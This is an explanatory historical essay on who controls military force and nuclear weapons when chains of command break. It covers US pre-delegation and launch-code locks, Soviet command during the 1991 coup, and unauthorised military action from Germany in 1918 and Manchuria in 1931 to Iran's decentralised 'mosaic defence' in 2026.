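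The situation in the second row was perhaps the most dangerous. Burr points out that the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet troops had overrun US forces in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower accepted this risk because he thought the Soviet leaders would not invite their own destruction by attacking.

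The limits also depended on the commander's own view of the facts. He had to make every effort to consult the president, but only as far as was "consistent with the preservation of his command". In practice, a commander who wanted to fire would decide for himself whether there was time to ask, whether the attack was a major one and whether communications with Washington had failed. A president could punish him afterwards for a bad decision, but by then it might have started a nuclear war.

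Eisenhower worried most that the authority would spread down the chain of command. In June 1958 he remarked that delegating it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". That December he insisted that it go no lower, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders so that they all understood the instructions the same way. He was right that officers further down might interpret his order differently, but he had no obvious way of checking what they had told their subordinates.

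Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation around 1960 and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote that Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, had passed his authority to use nuclear weapons on to subordinates, including the head of the Seventh Fleet. This account is one researcher's memory of what he learned from officers, so it is weaker evidence than the signed instructions. If Ellsberg was right, more people could lawfully start a nuclear war than a president would have been told if he had asked.

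### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

In January 1961, within days of Kennedy taking office, Bundy warned him that under the arrangement, a subordinate commander facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy let the instructions stand. According to Blair (2014), in *MAD Fiction*, he neither revoked the old letters nor signed new ones because he feared how the Pentagon would react if he overruled a revered general like Eisenhower.

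Kennedy's silence left commanders to interpret their own authority. Blair writes that General Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, had no doubt that he could send the launch order if he lost contact with Kennedy. Blair cites no document showing what Power believed. But Eisenhower's instructions were still in force, so Power would have had good grounds for that belief if the United States had come under nuclear attack.

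During the same crisis, senior defence officials wanted to answer any bomber attack with conventional weapons. The historian Christopher Bright, whose research the National Security Archive published, found that they did not realise how far air-defence plans and deployments relied on nuclear weapons alone. Nobody had disobeyed the officials, but they did not know what their own air-defence units could do without nuclear weapons.

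McNamara turned against pre-delegation soon afterwards. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions, and Johnson did. According to the National Security Archive, the new instructions were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. It is not clear why McNamara recommended them.

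Part of this became public in September 1957, when U.S. News & World Report asked General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, whether he needed the president's permission to use an atomic rocket. He replied that the president had already approved the use of any weapon against a hostile aircraft. Few people noticed until the New York Times reported on the interview a year later. The Pentagon then discovered that it had cleared Partridge's remarks itself, and it issued stricter rules against discussing the subject.

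During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority, six months after he had renewed it. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. The historian David Rosenberg mentioned the instructions in print in 1983. The first documents came out in 1998 and the instructions themselves in 2001, with some passages still secret. Studies by Blair indicate that pre-delegation continued at least until the late 1980s. Voters therefore had no way to judge an arrangement that elected presidents knowingly chose for most of the Cold War.

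### Why Kennedy ordered locks

The first coded locks were a response to the weapons in Europe, where small American detachments had custody of bombs and warheads intended for allied forces. By early 1961, some people in Washington doubted how well this worked. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, the State Department lawyer John Pender tried to find out what happened at the sites, but key Pentagon officials held that actual procedures there were none of his department's business. Pender thought that members of Congress who had seen the sites would soon ask his department whether American custody was legal and effective.

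In July 1961 Pender briefed a colleague on a proposal by Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, for devices that would prevent a weapon from detonating until someone deliberately released it. Stern considered accidental detonation a real possibility. According to OpEdNews, an electronic device could prevent both premature and unauthorised detonation but was years away. A mechanical device could stop unauthorised use sooner, but it would not prevent every premature detonation.

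In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, for both American and allied units. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, dates the arrival of the devices to 1960–62 and calls them "prescribed action links". Stevens, an engineer at Sandia, where much of the work took place, treats the control of use as a discipline separate from safety and security. A weapon that is safe against accidents and well protected from theft can still be used by the people guarding it.

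Kennedy wanted the locks to stop anyone who had a weapon but no permission to use it, such as allied troops, a terrorist group or an American unit acting on its own. They could not stop a mistaken order from a president, because the codes would come with the order. They also gave little protection against a commander with pre-delegated authority, because he would need the codes too. Much therefore depended on how far down the chain of command the codes went.

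Military commands resisted for much the same reason they had resisted civilian custody: after a surprise attack, the code might never arrive. Blair, a critic of Strategic Air Command, writes that secret official studies found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. A general who expected Washington to be destroyed in the first minutes of a war had good reason to want his crews to hold everything they needed to launch.

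### Eight zeros

This worry was especially strong for the Minuteman missile, because its crews might have had only minutes to launch before Soviet missiles hit them. According to Blair, McNamara was shocked and outraged when Blair told him about the all-zero code in 2004, and wanted to know who had authorised it.

Ten years later, the Air Force prepared a document for Congress denying that a code of eight zeros had ever been used to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with evidence from Air Force files. A technical manual in force in 1973 listed eight zeros as the normal setting of the panel that supplied the code, and the launch checklist of the time had no step for entering a different one. A March 1978 manual included such a step, and Blair writes that it was the first in a series going back to 1962 to mention unlock codes.

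Blair's best evidence is Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977. It describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres and so end their "independent launch capability". After that, crews would receive the code only as part of a launch order from higher authority. The Air Force historians were writing decades before the dispute and had no reason to help Blair's case. Their account leaves little doubt that until 1977 Minuteman crews had the code that was supposed to keep them from launching without permission.

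It is less certain that the code was eight zeros. The history refers to a code but does not give it, and the manual describes only the setting "under normal conditions". Blair's account of an actual launch procedure relies on his own memory as a former launch officer and on that of the thousands of others who, he says, could confirm it. He is probably right, since a checklist that never tells the crew to change the setting implies that it stays the same. The Air Force may have been using "code" in a narrower sense. Even if it was right about the zeros, its denial left out the 1977 change, which mattered much more to Congress than the digits did.

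Even though everyone knew the code, one person could not fire a missile alone, because the two-person rule still applied. Crews had orders to act only on a message they could check against authentication codes in their safe. Each squadron of fifty missiles had five crews, and the others could veto a launch one crew had started. An unauthorised launch would therefore have needed a conspiracy, or at least a failure by several people at once. But these safeguards depended on people following the rules, while a code that had to come from outside would have prevented an unauthorised launch even if they didn't.

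Blair writes that crew members regularly slept on duty, in violation of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force ignored it. In the 1970s Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. To make up for having only one officer awake, it removed the code from the launch centres. As a result, the lock that McNamara thought he had secured in the 1960s began to work as he had intended about nine years after he left office.

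## Who holds nuclear weapons when a government is overthrown or cut off?

In 1977, Strategic Air Command took the enabling code out of its Minuteman launch centres, which moved the ability to launch from the crews to their superiors. This protects a country against a rogue crew, but it doesn't help if plotters capture the superiors or if two rival leaders both claim to be the government.

Nuclear states differ in how long they keep this ability under central control. The table combines Arceneaux's three types of control with Narang's judgments about individual countries.

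| Type of control | When commanders get the ability to use the weapons | Condition of the weapons in peacetime | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative | In peacetime | Assembled and mounted, with few or no locks | Accidental or unauthorised use | British missile submarines |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | Parts stored separately but close together, with locks that users can bypass | Unintended escalation | Pakistan |
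| Assertive | Late in a crisis or war | Parts dispersed, with extensive locks | An enemy kills the leaders before they can give the order | China |

The crew of a British Trident submarine can launch without a code from shore because all the information they need is on board. They could still fire if an attack had destroyed London, and each prime minister leaves handwritten instructions on board for that situation. Plotters who seized the government would not have to unlock the weapons, but they would have to persuade the crew that their orders were genuine. Narang thinks states like Britain accept this arrangement because they have great confidence in their personnel and procedures.

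Pakistan appears to store its warheads and launchers separately in peacetime. Narang expects that if the Indian army mobilised on the border, Pakistan would assemble its short-range Nasr missiles and send them towards the front, where India might cut their links to headquarters. Each brigadier with a Nasr battery might then have to judge for himself whether the state was about to fall, so Pakistan could have ten thresholds for using nuclear weapons instead of one. A coup might change control of the weapons much less, because the army runs the arsenal. When General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, overthrew the elected government in October 1999, the officers in charge of the weapons already answered to him.

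China has kept most of its warheads in a central depot, away from the missiles. Every step towards readiness apparently needs the approval of the chair of the Central Military Commission, and missile units practise mounting warheads for a scenario in which China has already suffered a nuclear attack. A rogue colonel could do very little in this system, but a usurper whom the officers accepted as chair could do a great deal.

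### The Soviet system

The Soviet Union also kept control over nuclear launches close to the central leadership. Colonels carrying a briefcase followed its last president, Mikhail Gorbachev, everywhere. According to The World (2016), the briefcase, known as the "nuclear button", was a portable link to the command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) describes it as a terminal, code-named Cheget, with which the president could prepare and send a launch authorisation. The defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseyev, also had terminals.

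After a launch was authorised, someone still had to enter the enabling codes into the control systems, in some cases at the launch site. The General Staff, the military's central planning and command body, controlled those codes. But in The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* (1992), an unnamed Western analyst says that most Soviet systems could physically work without any authorisation.

Soviet engineers also built a system, called Perimeter, for an attack that killed the leadership. Daily Kos' *If you would understand anything, observe its beginning and its development* (2009), an author interview about a book on the subject, explains how it worked. A leader who received warning of an imminent strike could switch it on instead of deciding within six to ten minutes whether to retaliate. The decision then passed to three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow.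 They had to check that the switch was on, that all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and that seismic and other evidence showed nuclear explosions. If all three conditions held, they could launch.

Perimeter therefore left the last decision to people, though very few of them. The Soviet Union had automated more of the steps below that decision. In *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (Los Angeles Times, 1991), Blair said that top leaders could bypass the whole chain of command and fire unmanned missiles by remote command. Soviet missile crews, unlike American ones, might therefore never get the chance to refuse an order. The problem in August 1991 was at the top, although the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told the newspaper that people usually worry about losing control from below, to terrorists or a mad battery commander.

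### How the plotters cut off Gorbachev

The plotters wanted to stop a new treaty, due to be signed on 20 August, that would have given the Soviet republics more autonomy. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, led the plot, and Yazov joined it. Gorbachev was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. Nine General Staff officers had come with him to operate the briefcase. They worked three at a time from a guest house about a hundred metres from where he was staying. Two Russian prosecutors, Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov, later took testimony from several of the officers, and Tsypkin translated it.

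At 16:32 on 18 August the duty crew's equipment signalled that its communications had failed, and the television went blank. One radio telephone still reached a nearby exchange, where the staff blamed "a breakdown" and soon stopped answering. General Valentin Varennikov, who commanded the ground forces and belonged to the plot, told the senior duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, that this was how it should be, that it would last 24 hours and that the president knew about it. Kirillov then asked a KGB general what was happening, and the general told him it was none of his business. He tried the direct line to Gorbachev, but it was dead too.

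In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev ran the General Staff division responsible for the president's terminal. He learned of the fault after 17:00, asked someone to look into it and went home. At 7:45 the next morning, a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. By then Boldyrev had heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power, and he understood that the rock slide was a cover story. His superior ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew to Moscow, but he could not telephone them until a deputy head of the KGB allowed it.

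The relief crew had spent the night at a military resort without radio or television. When they arrived for their shift, a border guard colonel told them that their passes were no longer valid and lent them a transistor radio. From it they learned that Gorbachev was supposedly too ill to govern. They knew he was well, because he was due to fly to Moscow that day and nobody had cancelled the flight.

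Both crews flew to Moscow that evening in the president's plane. They had erased the terminal's memory, and they handed the terminal to representatives of the General Staff. Gorbachev had no working terminal until he returned in the early hours of 22 August.

Early reports were more alarming. Time's *Where Was the Black Box?* repeated a claim that the men who arrested Gorbachev had seized the briefcase and its codes. The officers' testimony is better evidence because they handled the device. The terminal had also been erased, so it was useless to anyone. But the plotters hardly needed Gorbachev's briefcase to threaten a launch, since Yazov had his own.

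### Who could still have launched?

The people who should have known who held the nuclear weapons gave different answers. Tsypkin and the Moscow Times report most of them, and the National Security Archive (2021) published the record of Gorbachev's answer.

| Witness | Claim | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Boldyrev, of the General Staff | Without the president's terminal, the whole command system was disabled | His own division had lost the terminal |
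| Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff | He changed the codes, which made all three briefcases useless | Some people suspected him of backing the coup |
| Yuri Maslyukov, head of the Military-Industrial Commission | The General Staff could retaliate without the president's authorisation | He supervised the arms industry, not the missile forces |
| Stepankov, the prosecutor | The generals of the army and the KGB had control, and the briefcase was not essential | He was building a case against the plotters |
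| Gorbachev | The weapons were never out of central control | He was asking the West to support his government |

Boldyrev and Maslyukov could both be right if there was more than one way to launch. If the General Staff could use its enabling codes without authorisation, the loss of the president's terminal would have stopped the normal procedure but left the missiles usable. This is an inference, but it fits most of the testimony, and Blair reached much the same conclusion as Maslyukov.

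Stepankov probably overstated his case. The KGB controlled the president's telephones and his gates, so it could cut him off, but none of the testimony shows that it could fire a missile. A single general probably could not have launched one alone either. The Soviet space scientist Roald Sagdeyev said that the chief of the General Staff had to combine codes held by the president and the defence minister. Time reported in 1992 that the president's briefcase worked only together with the defence minister's. Blair also found strong barriers against a launch by any one part of the leadership.

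Command seems to have remained intact in Moscow during the coup, but Gorbachev was no longer part of it. On 21 August the foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, said that the missiles had been "under control of the competent bodies" throughout, and President George H. W. Bush saw no reason for concern, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms*. Bessmertnykh's statement may well be true if the competent body was the General Staff. Gorbachev went further on 2 September, when the American senator Sam Nunn asked whether he had kept control during the coup and he answered, "Absolutely." Nunn was rightly not reassured, because Gorbachev had been without a telephone and could not have ordered a launch or stopped one.

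Even the Soviet president's formal authority over the military was not entirely clear. General Konstantin Kobets, who led the official review of the military's conduct in the 1991 coup, told a parliamentary hearing in February 1992 that no law had made the president supreme commander in peacetime. The transcript appears in the *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996).

Blair found that if the president died or lost office, a spare terminal was to go to the vice-president, Gennady Yanaev, whom the plotters had made acting president. Only the military could activate it, and Tsypkin found no evidence that it did. He reports that operators in Moscow switched off Yazov's and Moiseyev's terminals as well. He thinks senior officers feared that if they gave Yanaev the symbol of supreme power, they would face revenge from Gorbachev or the anger of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president,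 who was leading the resistance. Tsypkin also writes that Yanaev was drunk throughout the coup. If Tsypkin is right, a few officers kept every politician out of the nuclear command system for three days.

In July 1991 Blair told Congress that he doubted anyone could find a single nuclear weapon in the Baltic republics or the other unstable regions of the Soviet Union. According to the National Security Archive, there were still tactical nuclear weapons in 14 of the 15 Soviet republics, and the American government did not know it.

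### The reported pact to disobey

Three commanders held the strategic weapons themselves: General Yuri Maksimov of the Strategic Rocket Forces, General Yevgeny Shaposhnikov of the air force, and the head of the navy. Tsypkin cites "well-informed sources" who say the three agreed to keep the plotters from sending commands to the nuclear forces. Johnson's 2011 book review, *Living on the Edge*, calls the agreement a pact to disobey any launch order from the plotters.

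The best evidence of resistance to the coup is a reported order by Maksimov for his mobile SS-25 missiles to return to their bases. Blair said American intelligence had overheard the order, according to a Chicago Tribune report of 28 August 1991 reproduced on Vukutu, a personal blog. Blair thought Maksimov was defying the coup by reducing the missiles' readiness and cutting their links to its leaders. Johnson adds that Maksimov knew American satellites would see the missiles move and that Washington would understand.

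The order to bring missiles home is fairly well documented, but its purpose is not. Yazov had told the armed forces to guard their weapons more closely, and a commander might have given the order for that reason alone. Yazov had also ordered higher combat readiness. Kobets testified that the readiness order reached missile submarines in the Arctic and that crews armed their aircraft, although he did not say whether with nuclear weapons. Shaposhnikov told the same hearing that the fleets had only partly carried out the readiness measures. If Blair and Kobets are both right, some Soviet nuclear forces were standing down while others were preparing for action, which a foreign government could easily have misread.

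The pact is plausible, because Shaposhnikov opposed the coup and told Yazov so in person on 20 August. But accounts of it came out after the coup had failed, when officers had a strong reason to say they had resisted. Nobody is known to have ordered a launch, so the three commanders never had to keep their promise.

### The soldiers outside parliament

The coup collapsed in front of the White House, the Russian parliament building where Yeltsin and his supporters had gathered. Yazov had brought more than 350 tanks into Moscow. On the evening of 19 August his deputy Vladislav Achalov ordered General Pavel Grachev, the commander of the airborne troops, to arrest Yeltsin. By Grachev's account, he and his deputies refused. He then called Viktor Karpukhin, the commander of the KGB's elite special forces unit, Alpha, and Karpukhin agreed not to carry out the order either.

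Alexander Golts, who retells this in The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup*, thinks Grachev wanted to end up on the winning side and does not credit him with democratic convictions. Grachev had sent a battalion of paratroopers to the parliament, telling the plotters that it had secured the building and Yeltsin that it had come to protect him. Officers also feared being blamed for any deaths, as they had been after troops attacked demonstrators in Tbilisi in 1989. The plotters would not put their orders in writing, which must have increased that fear.

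Brusstar and Jones (1995), in *The Russian Military's Role in Politics*, describe Grachev less favorably. At midday on 20 August, after his supposed refusal, he met Achalov and KGB officials to plan an attack on the parliament. He later testified that he thought it a "dubious idea" but kept his opinion to himself. General Boris Gromov, also at the meeting, said that nobody refused his task. Grachev and Shaposhnikov did privately promise Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order to attack. Brusstar and Jones think the crowds mattered more than these promises, because Yazov called off the advance that night after Achalov reported the size of the crowd around the building.

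Other accounts still credit disobedience. The Moscow Times (2019) attributes the halt largely to commanders who would not carry out the plotters' orders, and The Spectator Australia's *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union* (2026) says that the army's refusal to fire on protesters doomed the plot. But at the hearing, Kobets spoke of a final assault as an order that someone might have given. The evidence for reluctance is therefore much stronger than the evidence for open refusal. Reluctance was enough because Yazov shared it. Shaposhnikov said that he would never have left Yazov's office after their argument if Yazov had been fully committed.

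On the morning of 21 August the ministry's senior officers told Yazov to withdraw the troops, and he agreed. Thirty-one members of the high command lost their posts in the reviews that followed. According to Shaposhnikov, almost everyone had obeyed the order to raise readiness, and he did not punish them for that. He dismissed those who had gone further, for example by holding meetings in support of the coup.

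### Algeria in 1961 and Incirlik in 2016

Thirty years earlier, France faced a revolt in the territory where it tested its nuclear bombs. On the night of 21 April 1961, four retired generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. A nuclear device was awaiting a test at Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara. The French team exploded it on 25 April, as the revolt was falling apart, with a yield of less than a kiloton.

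The date, the place and the low yield are well established, but the motive is not. De Gaulle's government may have hurried the test to keep the device from the rebels, or the test may have been due at about that time anyway. The low yield is consistent with either a rushed test or a failed experimental design. According to some later accounts, General Maurice Challe, one of the rebel leaders, asked the officers at the site to save the bomb for him. Even if he did, that doesn't show that he planned to use it, and a test device on a tower would have needed much more work before an aircraft could drop it. But until the test destroyed the device, he could still have captured it and bargained with it.

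The nuclear weapons at Incirlik air base in southern Turkey belonged to the United States. After part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan on 15 July 2016, the authorities arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van. They accused him of helping the plotters, whose fighter jets had refuelled in the air from Incirlik's tankers. They also cut the base's outside electricity supply for about a week, and the American forces there ran on generators.

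Independent analysts estimated at the time that the United States kept about 50 nuclear bombs there in underground vaults, which the American government neither confirms nor denies. Any bombs there had coded locks and were in the custody of American personnel. Van's arrest did not change that, and there is no public evidence that either side in the coup tried to reach the bombs. The risk was that Turkey controlled the power supply, the airspace and the land around the base, so a longer conflict could have left the Americans guarding weapons that they could neither use nor fly out.

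### What protected the weapons

Coded locks protect a government only if the people who control the codes are loyal to it. The locks probably gave the most protection at Incirlik, where the people with the codes were not involved in the conflict. Their protection was much less certain in Moscow. Moiseyev may have blocked the briefcases by changing the codes, but a chief of staff who could lock out the plotters could also have locked out Gorbachev on their behalf.

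Divided custody did more to protect the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. The KGB had the telephone lines, Yazov had a terminal, the General Staff had the enabling codes and the three services had the weapons, so no faction had everything it needed to use them. South Africa had gone further in the 1980s. It stored its six bombs in pieces and could assemble them only if politicians, soldiers and scientists all took part. But divided custody works only while the people who share it disagree, or at least hesitate. If the coup had seemed likely to succeed on its first day, Soviet officers could have activated Yanaev's terminal and said they were following the rules of succession.

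Their choices therefore mattered most in August 1991, and depended heavily on who seemed likely to win. Yeltsin later broke up the KGB. The president's bodyguards, telephones and bunkers now come under agencies that answer to him alone, and Tsypkin thought in 2004 that cutting off Vladimir Putin's telephones would not be easy. As far as he could tell, nobody had changed the nuclear command system itself, so the General Staff could presumably still launch without the president.

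## When do units use force their government did not order?

The officers who held the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons during the 1991 coup never used them. In other crises, military units have attacked, or prepared to attack, while their government was trying to make peace. These units were usually following a superior officer's orders or instructions given in advance, and were rarely rebelling. The chain of command had broken higher up, between senior officers and politicians.

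In Germany in 1918, Japan in 1931 and Iran in 2026, the armed forces answered to an emperor or a religious leader, while a separate civilian government handled most of the diplomacy. Civilian ministers could promise other countries a ceasefire, but they had no authority to order one.

### The German fleet's last attack

In October 1918 Germany was losing the First World War, and its new chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, was seeking an armistice through the American president, Woodrow Wilson. To meet one of Wilson's conditions, the government agreed on 20 October to stop submarine attacks on passenger ships. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who directed the naval war, recalled the submarines and concluded that they were free to support the battle fleet. Two days later he sent an officer with an oral order for the fleet's commander, Admiral Franz von Hipper, to prepare an attack on the British.

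Hipper planned to send light ships to raid the coast of Flanders and the Thames estuary. He expected the British fleet to come south to intercept them, cross lines of mines and submarines, and meet the German battleships off the Dutch coast. The British had many more ships, so he could hardly have expected a decisive victory. Some officers hoped that a success would improve the armistice terms, but in their papers they wrote more about the navy's honour and its claim to a future after the war.

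Max, the chancellor, did not know about the plan. Scheer later maintained that he had told both him and the emperor that the fleet had regained its freedom of action. That was true, but it would have meant little to anyone who didn't know that an attack was being prepared. Scheer could also argue that he owed Max nothing more, because the emperor commanded the navy and the chancellor had no place in its chain of command. On 28 October, two days before the fleet was due to sail, a reform made the chancellor responsible to parliament for the emperor's politically important acts, including military ones.

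The government had not heard of the planned attack and so could not stop it, but the sailors did. As the ships gathered off Wilhelmshaven on 29 October, rumours spread that the officers wanted to die in a final battle. Some men stayed ashore, and on several battleships stokers put out the boiler fires. Hipper called off the operation and had hundreds of men arrested. He sent one squadron to Kiel, where protests over the arrests turned into an uprising, and by 9 November the monarchy had fallen.

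Scheer had the ships, the ammunition and the communications. Of the five parts of practical control, he lacked only the willingness of the crews. The mutiny stopped the admirals from disrupting Max's negotiations, but it did not give him control of the fleet, because the mutinous sailors did not obey the chancellor either.

### The explosion near Mukden

The Japanese officers who seized Manchuria in 1931 had willing soldiers. The Kwantung Army, a garrison of about 10,000 men, guarded a Japanese-owned railway in this region of north-eastern China. Two of its staff officers, Colonel Seishirō Itagaki and Lieutenant Colonel Kanji Ishiwara, wanted Japan to take the whole region. On the night of 18 September, a Japanese lieutenant set off a small charge on the track near Mukden, now Shenyang. The blast did so little damage that a train soon passed over the spot. The army blamed Chinese troops,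 attacked their barracks and had taken the city by the next day.

The plotters needed the explosion because the garrison was there to protect the railway, and an attack on the track gave them grounds to fight without asking Tokyo. Their commander, General Shigeru Honjō, probably did not know that they had staged the explosion, and he approved the wider attack that night.

The government in Tokyo had more warning than Max. The foreign minister, Kijūrō Shidehara, had received reports that officers were planning something, and the army minister sent Major General Yoshitsugu Tatekawa to Mukden to restrain them. The plotters heard about his trip and brought their plan forward. Tatekawa sympathised with them. He arrived on the evening of 18 September, let them entertain him, and had not delivered his message when the shooting began.

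The next day, the cabinet of Prime Minister Reijirō Wakatsuki decided to keep the fighting from spreading. On 21 September the commander of the Japanese army in Korea sent troops across the border into Manchuria without the required permission from the emperor. Within a day the cabinet agreed to pay for them, and the emperor approved the move afterwards.

Wakatsuki had few ways to reverse any of this. The army answered directly to the emperor, and it could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. The cabinet controlled money, but cutting off supplies would have stranded Japanese soldiers in the middle of a campaign that much of the public supported. In terms of Feaver's formula, the plotters were almost certain to be detected but very unlikely to be punished. Another Kwantung Army officer, who had arranged the murder of Manchuria's ruler, Zhang Zuolin, in 1928, lost his post but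 never faced trial. Itagaki later became army minister, and the emperor made Honjō a baron.

Senior officers in Tokyo could still stop the Kwantung Army. In late November 1931 the chief of the General Staff, using authority the emperor had delegated to him, ordered it to abandon an advance on the city of Jinzhou, and it pulled back. It took Jinzhou in January, after Wakatsuki's cabinet had fallen. Orders from Tokyo could therefore change what the units did, but the cabinet did not control the generals who could give those orders.

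### Iran's 31 commands

Scheer and Itagaki had to work around their governments, whereas Iran's planners prepared units to fight on without one. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, usually called the Guards, is separate from Iran's regular army and controls the country's ballistic missiles. Farhadi (2026) notes in *Is Iran's regime at a breaking point?* that the Guards are subordinate to the supreme leader, the cleric who heads the state. They have never answered to the foreign minister or the elected president.

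General Mohammad Ali Jafari developed Iran's "mosaic defence" plan after watching American forces invade Afghanistan and Iraq. According to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026), the Revolutionary Guards announced it in 2005, having seen how quickly highly centralised governments lost wars once an enemy struck their leaders. Jafari put it into practice after he took command of the Guards in 2007, reorganising them into 31 provincial commands, each with its own headquarters, intelligence and weapons stocks. Each can also call on the local Basij, a volunteer militia. If a province loses contact with Tehran, its commander can keep fighting.

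Jafari was preparing for an American ground invasion. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Militant Republic of Iran* (2026) describes mosaic defence as a plan for the Guards' ground forces to spread out among the population and fight as guerrillas. In 2026, however, the attacks came from the air, and Iran answered mostly with missiles and drones. A missile commander who decides alone to hit a port in another country may bring that country into the war, while an infantry commander who decides alone to ambush a tank affects only a small part of it.

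Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, trace the freedom to fire missiles to Iran's war with Iraq in the 1980s, when they say Iran learned that missile and rocket units fought better if they did not need approval from senior officers. Yet Iran does not seem to have relied on dispersed command in its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. Israel set out to kill top commanders in the first 48 hours, and Iranian salvos became less coordinated as the war went on. Carvalho and Rego think the commanders' deaths and the loss of launchers both contributed. They argue that Iran learned from that war and that the American military build-up before the 2026 war gave it time to prepare.

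### "Not our choice"

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, in the first hours, and also the commander of the Guards. Iranian units kept firing at Israel, at American bases and at Arab states across the Gulf. One strike hit a port in Oman, which often mediates between Iran and the United States.

On 1 March, Al Jazeera asked Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about that strike. According to NDTV's *Oman Not Our Choice*, he said it "was not our choice". He said Iran's military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were following general instructions they had received in advance. His answer can be read in three ways.

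| Explanation | What it means | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Surviving leaders did not want the strike and could not prevent it | Attacks that continue after leaders try to stop them |
| Delegation as designed | The unit acted on instructions that leaders had approved | Leaders who defend the system and keep the instructions in force |
| Convenient denial | Someone in authority wanted the strike, and Araghchi disowned it | Apologies to useful neighbours while similar attacks go on |

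Araghchi himself lent support to the idea of delegation. On the same day, he posted a message that praised "Decentralized Mosaic Defense" and claimed that bombing the capital had not affected Iran's ability to fight. The two statements are compatible if leaders had accepted in advance that units acting alone would sometimes choose bad targets. He also told Al Jazeera that the armed forces had already been warned to be careful about their targets. If that warning reached them after the war began, they were less isolated than he claimed.

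The foreign minister also had a motive to exaggerate. NDTV, citing the Associated Press, notes that his remarks could be an excuse meant to calm Iran's neighbours. By blaming isolated units, he could apologise to Oman without giving up the attacks or admitting that anyone in Tehran had made a mistake. He was also never in a position to speak for the Guards, so "our choice" may have meant only that the foreign ministry and the president had not chosen the target. That would have been true even if the Guards' high command had ordered every missile launch.

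Iran sometimes denied an attack instead of using this excuse. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* reports that Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian missile on 4 March and that Azerbaijan accused Iran of a drone attack the next day. The head of Iran's armed forces denied both claims. Analysts told RFE/RL that some weapons may have hit hotels and shopping malls in the Gulf because units acted without coordination or because of simple navigation errors. Those strikes can't show whether a commander chose the target, because a missile can go off course and hit the wrong building no matter who ordered the launch.

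### Could Tehran still direct the fire?

Events in Qatar suggest that by the middle of March someone in Iran could restrain the units carrying out attacks. On 18 March Iran hit Qatar's main gas complex, and President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's largest gas field if it attacked Qatar again. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026) recorded no further Iranian attacks on Qatar in the following six days. Over the same period, Iranian drone attacks on Bahrain rose from two a day on 21 and 22 March to 36 on 23 March and 19 on 24 March.

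Commanders choosing targets independently are unlikely to have all decided to spare Qatar at once. But six days is a short time, and perhaps only a few commands had been attacking Qatar. We also can't infer much from this evidence about 1 March, when the Guards had just lost their commander and the supreme leader. Control may have failed in the first days of the war and recovered soon after.

According to Azernews' *Iran's internal power struggle deepens amid escalation in Middle East*, President Masoud Pezeshkian reportedly apologised to Iran's neighbours in March and promised that the escalation would stop. Hours later, air defences were engaging drones over Dubai and Abu Dhabi, and channels linked to the Guards allegedly told people to ignore him. The president apparently had less influence than whoever was directing the fire. Azernews hedges most of its account, and Iranian officials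 have denied any split. Even if the account is all true, the units may have been obeying their own commanders, who had made no such promise.

Israel's military made the opposite claim on 24 March, saying that soldiers in some Iranian missile units were refusing to go to their launch sites because they feared Israeli strikes. This is plausible, since Israel had announced more than 600 strikes on missile sites. But Israel was fighting these units and had an incentive to describe them as demoralised. The Institute for the Study of War counted nine waves of missiles against Israel in its report for that day, about as many as on other recent days. Any refusals were therefore too few to reduce the number of waves noticeably.

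### The strait that was open for a day

On 17 April, during a ceasefire, Araghchi announced that the Strait of Hormuz was "completely open" to commercial ships. The next day the Guards' navy attacked several ships and declared that no vessel could pass.

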